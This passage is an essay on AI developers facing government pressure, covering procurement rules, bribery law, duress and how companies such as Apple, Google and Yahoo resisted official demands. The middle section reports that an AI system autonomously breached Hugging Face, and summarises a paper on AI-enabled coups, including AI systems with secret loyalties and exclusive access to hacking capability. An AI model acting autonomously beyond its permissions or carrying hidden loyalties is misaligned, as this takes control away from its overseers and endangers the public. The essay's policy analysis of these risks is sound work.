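Some official pressure would make models more trustworthy, or at least aims to. Under the July 2025 order on "woke" AI, federal agencies may buy only language models that are truthful, acknowledge uncertainty and act as "neutral, nonpartisan tools" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). These are reasonable requirements for a chatbot that officials will use. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless users prompt them or can readily see them, so the order is partly a disclosure rule. In October 2026 a Pentagon memo reminded acquisition leaders that the White House's rules are mandatory and gave them template wording specifying the documents vendors must provide to show compliance.

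The order gives only one example of an "ideological dogma", diversity, equity and inclusion, which the administration opposes. Gregory, citing research by the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, argues that officials use words such as "biased" to disqualify companies that keep civil rights protections. The obvious test is whether the Pentagon would reject a model slanted in the president's favour. The public cannot apply this test, because vendors send their documentation to the department. It would help if the department published that documentation and named the models it rejected.

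The order covers only what federal agencies buy. A developer that also changes its public chatbot has done more than officials required and needs a reason other than the order for doing so.

Testing before release is harder to classify because it is both a safeguard and a form of special access. Under the voluntary scheme announced in June 2026, the government encourages companies to submit models for cybersecurity testing 30 days before release, according to the digital rights group EFF. This makes the public safer if the testers look only for dangers and tell the developer what they find, but if the same officials can also use the model for their own hacking, they get a month's lead over everyone else. The outcome depends on who does the testing and what they may keep, so those terms should be public. EFF objects that the government treated developers unevenly by placing export controls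 on Anthropic's models while leaving others with similar hacking capabilities to the voluntary scheme.

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor and have a board committee review the results, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* points out that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

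A company that agreed to audits under pressure would need no excuse, because audits make the company less likely to harm other people. Officials would still be acting unlawfully if they used an unrelated threat to make it agree. In this case, it isn't clear that the companies conceded much. Some were already taking similar steps, and on the same day Trump promised not to restrict AI development. A voluntary promise that takes the place of a binding law could benefit the companies more than it burdens them.

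### Is a safeguard a "thing of value"?

Developers gave the Pentagon weaker terms and received contracts, which looks like an exchange. American courts have read "anything of value" in bribery law broadly enough to include intangible benefits such as the promise of a job, and an official may care more about getting a model that rarely refuses than about getting a job. So the absence of a cash payment would not rule out bribery.

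Such a concession usually falls outside bribery law because the government receives it as an institution. Every government purchase exchanges public money for features that officials want, and a ministry that orders a faster truck is not taking a bribe. Corrupt intent would also be missing, because an official who buys a tool to carry out government policy is not misusing the position, even if the policy is bad.

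The answer changes if someone gains privately. Suppose a minister offers a developer a contract for lifting its restrictions so that the minister's election campaign can profile voters. The campaign gets something it would otherwise have to buy, and the minister has traded an official act for it. Warren looked for another kind of private interest when she asked whether anyone at the Pentagon had talked to Donald Trump Jr. or his representatives about the agreement with Reflection, which had not yet released a model. Her question is not evidence that anyone did.

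Altered political output is the hardest case, because a chatbot that praises the president before an election helps both the administration and the president's campaign. The closest comparison is a campaign contribution. If courts accepted that comparison, prosecutors would need to prove an explicit promise of an official act in return under *McCormick*, so a company that quietly adjusted its answers in the hope of goodwill would be safe.

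Bribery law therefore depends on who gains from a concession, not on who loses. The produce wholesaler's employee who paid an inspector $50 committed a crime, while a developer that exposes millions of people to surveillance may not have. This is reasonable because voters and legislators, not prosecutors, are supposed to judge policy. But voters and legislators can do that only if they know what the government has obtained.

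### Why exclusive access could be the gravest concession

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives a reason to worry most about special access. Anyone who seizes power today needs help from many people, such as soldiers, civil servants and engineers, who can refuse. The paper describes three ways AI could remove that check. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them, someone could build AI systems with secret loyalties, or a few people could get exclusive access to systems better than human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking.

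With exclusive access, a small group could develop weapons without employing anyone who might blow the whistle, or take control of the military's autonomous systems. Access would also help the group create the other two dangers, for example by hiding loyalties that nobody else has the skill to find. Forethought's argument implies that exclusive access is the worst concession a company can make to a government, because a successful coup would remove the courts, elections and journalists that might reverse the others, though Forethought does not rank the concessions itself.

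The paper acknowledges that its argument depends on AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025. Hacking is probably the skill closest to that level. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over an autonomous breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Breaking into one company is still much less difficult than taking command of an army. The hacking route also requires a military that already relies on autonomous weapons, so it will become more dangerous as militaries buy more of them.

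Forethought also assumes that few people will have the most capable systems. That is less true if several developers have similarly capable models, and EFF argues that rivals are already closing the gap with Anthropic's most restricted models. A 30-day preview would then give officials at most a 30-day lead. If a developer gave officials a model it never released, and rivals needed a year to match it, the lead would last a year. It could grow if AI speeds up AI research, as Forethought expects. Forethought thinks the danger is much greater with a single leading project, but does not think competition removes it.

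A third assumption is that nobody inside the state would stop the group. A preview that several agencies share and a congressional committee can inspect is much safer than one that goes to a leader's personal staff. Forethought recommends sharing capabilities with several independent parties for this reason. But the more people have a model that can hack, the more likely it is that one of them will misuse it or let it leak. Officials may therefore have an honest reason to keep such a model secret, which makes a dishonest reason easier to hide.

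The paper also suggests that developers write rules against helping with coups into government contracts and enforce them technically. An "all lawful uses" term would not forbid such a rule, because a coup is illegal. But a developer that must adjust its filters whenever the government asks, as Google reportedly must, could have trouble enforcing the rule if the people asking were planning the coup. A Google researcher told Nolan that agreements like these would be hard to tighten once far more capable models arrived. So exclusive access is the concession to refuse earliest, even though handing over user data does more harm today, at least to the person whose messages the police read.

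### Request 3

In request 3, the ministry will bar its contractors from buying from the developer unless the developer drops its ban on mass surveillance. Giving in would be compliance under commercial pressure, not a corrupt exchange, unless an official gains privately.

If the ministry says the ban is unnecessary because the law already forbids mass surveillance, it loses little by leaving the ban in the contract. If the law has a gap, as American law does for data bought from brokers, the ban protects people whom the law does not. The ministry's better argument is that it cannot let a supplier decide what counts as mass surveillance, but the contract could give that decision to a judge or an independent arbitrator. OpenAI's amendment suggests that a defence ministry can accept a written limit, but it begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so the Pentagon could argue that it only repeats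 existing law.

The developer should keep the ban, even though it would lose sales. Dropping it would take away people's privacy without giving them any say, and on a classified network they and the developer might never find out about the surveillance. Restoring the ban later would not erase what the ministry had already collected. If the legislature had openly authorised the surveillance and courts supervised it, the developer could drop the ban without doing wrong, or keep it and accept losing the ministry as a customer.

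## What a company under pressure can do, and what its choice shows

A developer under official pressure can keep a safeguard and accept the loss, but it can also sue, tell the public, give less than was asked, act with its rivals or leave the country. These options affect how much blame it deserves, because a plea of duress fails if the company had a reasonable alternative. Other companies have tried each of them, so when a company says it had no choice, we can compare that claim with their experience.

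### Refusing and going to court

In February 2016 a US judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone. The phone's user and his wife had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused, arguing that the same software could open other people's phones, and asked the judge to withdraw the order. The government had a strong case, because it had a warrant, the user was dead and the county that owned the phone had agreed to the search. About six weeks later the FBI got in with outside help and dropped the case. Apple paid legal fees and faced weeks of hostile publicity, and Donald Trump, then a candidate, called for a boycott. By refusing, Apple avoided creating a tool for opening other phones.

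Apple could argue before it had lost anything, but the law firms that Trump targeted in 2025 had to sue after the punishment had begun. Nearly a quarter of Perkins Coie's revenue came from 15 clients that held or competed for government contracts, and the executive order against the firm threatened those contracts. Perkins Coie sued on 11 March, five days after the order, and Judge Beryl Howell suspended much of it the next day. Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey also sued. By 27 June all four had won permanent rulings, according to Michigan Public's *A fourth judge has blocked a Trump executive order* (2025).

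The Justice Department said on 2 March 2026 that it would drop its appeals in the law firm cases, then changed its mind and got the court's permission to continue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. The D.C. Circuit heard the appeals on 14 May and reserved its decision. The government's best argument concerns security clearances, which it says courts have no authority to review. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* (2026) reports that Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the ruling against Anthropic, questioned whether precedent let the court decide the clearance issue. Two other judges asked whether a president could then deny clearances to people because of their race. The firms could therefore lose their clearances even if they keep most of their victory.

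Nine other firms avoided the orders, or got one lifted, by promising free legal work. By the time the last five settled, on 11 April 2025, judges had already suspended parts of the orders against three firms, so those five cannot easily claim that the courts offered no relief. They can still argue that clients who need officials' goodwill would have left no matter what a judge decided.

For a year, settling seemed to have done the firms little harm. *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals* (Masnick, 2026), a scathing piece about the firms that settled, relays the legal commentator David Lat's view that things had not gone badly for them, and adds that it is unclear how much of the promised work they have done. But in July 2026 the Justice Department subpoenaed all nine firms that settled, in a lawsuit that the American Bar Association had brought over the orders. It wanted their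 communications with Boris Epshteyn, Trump's personal lawyer, who had negotiated the deals. The department also subpoenaed the four firms that had sued, so the subpoenas do not show that settling made anyone worse off. It is more telling that some of the firms that settled feared a new executive order if they resisted. Settling had removed one threat but did not protect them from the next, whereas the four firms that sued each had a court ruling.

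The settlements also affected people who had no part in them. Masnick cites Lat's reporting that large firms are mostly missing from the lawsuits against the administration's policies. Law360's *Boutique Firms Emerge As Trump Admin's 'Achilles' Heel'* reports that small firms, which are less afraid of retribution, have taken on much of that work. This fits Svensson's finding on refusal power in Uganda, since a small firm whose clients include no government contractors has less to lose.

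### Telling the people affected, and giving less

Disclosing a demand can let the people it threatens defend themselves, even if the demand succeeds. In December 2010 US prosecutors investigating WikiLeaks obtained a sealed court order for the Twitter records of several people linked to the site, including an Icelandic member of parliament. Twitter persuaded the court to let it notify them, and three of them challenged the order. They lost and the government got the records, but without disclosure they would have had no hearing. Twitter gave up little beyond legal fees by disclosing the order.

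A company can also comply as narrowly as possible. In 2005 the US Justice Department demanded data from four search companies to help defend a law meant to keep children away from online pornography. It asked Google for two months of users' search queries, without names. Yahoo, Microsoft and AOL supplied some data, but Google refused. The department took Google to court and cut its request to 50,000 web addresses and 5,000 queries, and in March 2006 the judge allowed only the addresses. Google's main cost was again legal fees. The state's purpose was legitimate, but it turned out to need far less data than it had asked for.

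The best-known rules for narrow compliance come from the Global Network Initiative, which Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors. Yahoo had given Chinese police information that helped them jail a journalist, Shi Tao, for ten years. Under the initiative's principles and guidelines, a company should ask for each demand in writing, with its legal basis and the name and title of the responsible official. It should keep a record of oral demands, read every demand narrowly, and consider going to court over those that appear to break local law or international human rights standards. Because no company can challenge every demand, the guidelines list factors to weigh, such as the severity of the case and the chance of winning. Independent assessors check members' compliance.

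These steps suit a police force that cares about its own paperwork. The shipowner in the FCPA case repeatedly asked for an invoice, and the go-between's refusal became good evidence of extortion but didn't free the captain. Google was a member when it removed the Navalny app. In request 4, where police will arrest staff tonight unless they get a dissident's conversations, asking for the demand in writing might gain the developer a few hours.

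### Leaving the market

Google opened a Chinese search site in 2006 and censored it as Chinese rules required. In January 2010 it announced that hackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property and tried to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. It said it would stop censoring the site. Chinese officials replied that foreign companies had to follow Chinese law, and on 22 March Google began sending mainland users to its uncensored site in Hong Kong.

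Google's share of Chinese searches fell from about a third to about a fifth within the year, and its Chinese rival Baidu benefited. Analysts put Google's annual revenue in China at a few hundred million dollars, against about $24 billion worldwide, so it could afford to leave. By the end of 2014 the authorities had blocked nearly all of Google's services. Mainland users did not get freer search, because the state's filters blocked sensitive results from the Hong Kong site. Microsoft stayed and kept censoring its search engine, Bing. Leaving ended Google's part in the censorship but did not reduce the censorship. On Kutz's view of complicity, ending its part was still a reason to leave.

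A developer with a data centre in the country could not leave as cheaply, and an American developer can hardly leave the United States.

### Why refusing alone is harder

Numbers make it easier to test Gregory's comparison of rival developers to players in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a ministry has a contract worth 10 and wants developers to drop a safeguard. Two developers, A and B, can supply the model, and each values keeping the safeguard at 2. If both refuse, the ministry has no other supplier, so it accepts the safeguard and splits the contract between them. If both agree to drop the safeguard, they also split the contract. If only one agrees, that developer gets the whole contract.

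| | B refuses | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | A gets 7, B gets 7 | A gets 2, B gets 10 |
| **A accepts** | A gets 10, B gets 2 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

Whatever B does, A does better by accepting (10 instead of 7, or 5 instead of 2). The same is true for B, so both accept and get 5 each, although each would have got 7 if both had refused.

If the ministry also blacklists a developer that refuses alone, the developer's payoff falls by 4, from 2 to −2. A court can cancel the blacklisting, but that only restores the payoff to 2, which is still less than 5. A lawsuit can therefore protect a company that has refused, but it doesn't give the company a commercial reason to refuse. Even if the company wins in court, its rivals may take the work.

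Some other changes would make refusing worthwhile. If the safeguard were worth more than 5 to each developer, both would keep it whatever the other did. Customers and employees can raise its value by threatening to leave. Repeated contracts can also help. Suppose the ministry buys every year, and each developer refuses until the other accepts, then accepts every year after that. The first developer to accept gains 3 that year but loses 2 in every later year, so refusing is better if each developer values next year's money at more than 60% of this year's. But this works only if the developers can see each other's terms, and the Pentagon's contracts are mostly secret.

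Refusing together is harder when there are more suppliers. If a third developer will accept, A and B get 2 each by refusing, instead of 7. The Pentagon now has eight companies on its classified networks. The surest way to change the payoffs is a law that requires every developer to keep the safeguard, because none could then win business by dropping it.

### Refusing together

The developers in the table would both gain by agreeing to refuse, but American antitrust law makes such an agreement dangerous. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees, which it soon did. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that this was an illegal boycott, however good the cause. Safeguards, unlike fees, are not a matter of price, but the Court had already ruled in *FTC v.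 Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986) against dentists who agreed not to send X-rays to insurers. The dentists argued that insurers might misread the X-rays and harm patients, and developers would have to make a similar argument about safety.

The developers' best precedent is *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), which protected a boycott of white merchants by Black residents of a Mississippi county. Those residents wanted equal treatment and were not competing with each other for business, whereas developers are competitors, and the table shows that each of them would be better off. A court might accept that their gain is a safeguard and not money, but no developer could be sure of that in advance. The government that wanted the safeguard gone would also decide whether to prosecute.

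Companies may still lobby together, and each may publish its own policy and watch what the others do. In July 2020, days after China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong, Facebook, Google and Twitter each announced a pause in processing the Hong Kong authorities' requests for user data. The announcements came within about a day of each other, which made it harder to single out any one company. Google still supplied data in a few later cases, including one involving a threat to life.

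Employees can support a rival company when their employers will not. Hours after Anthropic sued in March 2026, staff at OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic*). They warned that punishing a leading American AI company would harm the country's scientific and industrial competitiveness. The 37 signatories included Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, according to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic*. Despite that headline, neither company was a party to the brief, and both made their own deals with the Pentagon.

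Even so, the court learned from the brief that people who understood the technology, and who worked for firms that stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion, did not believe the government. Staff can do more when they threaten to withhold their work. In 2018, protests by thousands of Google employees led the company not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage.

### Immunity for payers of harassment bribes

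Kaushik Basu proposed his change to bribery law in 2011, while he was chief economic adviser to India's finance ministry. It covers what he called harassment bribes, which people pay to get something the law already owes them. Under his rule the payer would commit no offence, the official would face roughly double the punishment, and an official convicted of taking a bribe would have to return it. At present both sides want to keep the payment secret because both could go to prison. Under Basu's rule, payers would gain by reporting the official once they had what they were owed, so an official who expected to be reported would have reason not to ask for a bribe.

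Suppose the payer gets a bribe of 10 back if the official is convicted, and a report has a 30% chance of leading to a conviction. Reporting then earns the payer 3 on average. If reporting takes time and trouble worth 1, the payer is better off reporting. But if the official's colleagues would then delay the payer's next licence, causing a loss of 5, the payer is better off staying silent.

Klaus Abbink and colleagues found in a laboratory experiment in India, published in 2014, that immunity for payers could reduce demands for bribes. It worked less well when payers had little to gain financially from reporting, and when officials could retaliate. Christoph Engel and colleagues tested unequal punishment in Germany and China for a different kind of bribe, one that buys a favour. Officials were less likely to deliver the favour when the law punished both sides equally. When only the official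 had much to fear, the payer could threaten to report the bribe unless the official kept the bargain. Both experiments used small stakes and people playing the part of officials, so they are a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size.

Together they support the limit Basu put on his own proposal. Immunity may help the developer in request 1, which has earned its licence, but it could make the corrupt deal in request 2 more reliable. The economist Jean Drèze objected on moral grounds that people who now refuse to pay bribes because it is wrong might start paying if it became legal. Retaliation is the greater difficulty for a large AI company, since the leader whose project receives the money may also control the prosecutors who would receive the company's report.

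India adopted a narrower rule in a 2018 amendment, which made giving a bribe an offence in its own right but excused people who were compelled to pay and reported it within seven days. The deadline does more than immunity alone would to separate people who paid out of fear from those who were happy to pay, though seven days may be too short for someone who still depends on the official.

None of this helps when the concession is a safeguard or a user's messages, which a court cannot order an official to pay back.

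### Making officials disclose their demands

Other proposals would make the government's demands public. Senator Bill Hagerty, a Republican, introduced the Disclose Government Censorship Act, which would require officials in the executive branch and Congress to publish their communications with online platforms about restricting content. A bill from another Republican senator, Roger Wicker, would require the platforms to disclose such requests. Congress has passed neither bill.

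Putting the duty on officials seems better, because a company that fears an official will also fear reporting that official. This would also help plaintiffs like those in *Murthy*, who could not connect particular removals to particular demands. Officials might well not send a message if they knew it would appear on a public website.

But the bills deal with content, so they would miss requests for money, special access or weaker usage restrictions. Hagerty's also makes exceptions for law enforcement and national security, and officials could fit most demands on AI companies under one of these. Some secrecy is justified, since police cannot announce whose account they are examining, but delayed publication would address much of that concern. A law could require officials to log each request when they make it, show the log to an independent inspector and publish it after a fixed period unless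 a judge extends the delay. It could also cover contract talks, at least by requiring the government to publish the usage terms it finally obtained.

### What the company does afterwards

When the demand stays secret, outsiders have to judge a company largely by its later behaviour. In 2007 Yahoo refused to give US intelligence agencies users' data without individual warrants. It fought the demand in a secret court and lost in 2008, after the government had asked for a fine of $250,000 a day. Yahoo could not tell anyone, so when leaked documents in 2013 listed it among the companies supplying data to the National Security Agency, it looked like a willing helper. The court did not release papers showing how hard Yahoo had resisted until 2014. When the law forbids a company to speak, its silence is therefore weak evidence against it, and its records are especially important because they can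 later show what it could not say at the time.

Useful records are made at the time of the demand and state which official made it, the words used, the legal basis and the alternatives the company considered. A company that writes its account after a scandal breaks has a strong incentive to say it was threatened. Missing records do not prove a corrupt deal, but a large company that documents its routine purchases should have to explain why it has no record of a $25 million request from a president's staff.

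A company can delay telling the public while disclosure would endanger someone. In request 4, the developer should say nothing until its staff are out of the country, then tell the dissident's family and the press. If it stays silent after that, it is probably protecting its business, since its employees no longer need the secrecy.

Reversing the concession is the most informative step because the company usually has to give something up to do it. A developer that dropped its surveillance ban under an ultimatum can restore it when the contract is renewed, or once a court has struck the ultimatum down. But it is not always clear when a threat has ended. The law firms that settled could cite the court rulings as a reason to abandon their promises, but those rulings protect other firms, and the president could still issue a new order. Hogan Lovells, which made no deal, has merged with Cadwalader,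 one of the nine firms that settled, and says Cadwalader's promises do not bind the merged firm. Firms that quietly do none of the promised work may also be reversing the concession, but outsiders cannot tell whether they ever meant to keep their promises.

Some concessions cannot be undone. Shi Tao served more than eight years in prison. Yahoo settled a lawsuit by his family and another jailed writer's family, and the next year it helped found the Global Network Initiative. Yahoo acted only after the lawsuit and a humiliating hearing in Congress, but the rules it helped write might have protected Shi.

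Google's reversal in China did not last as a policy. In 2018 The Intercept revealed that the company had been building Dragonfly, a censored search app for the Chinese market. Chinese officials had made no new threat that would explain the project. Employees protested, and in 2019 Google told the US Senate that it had ended Dragonfly.
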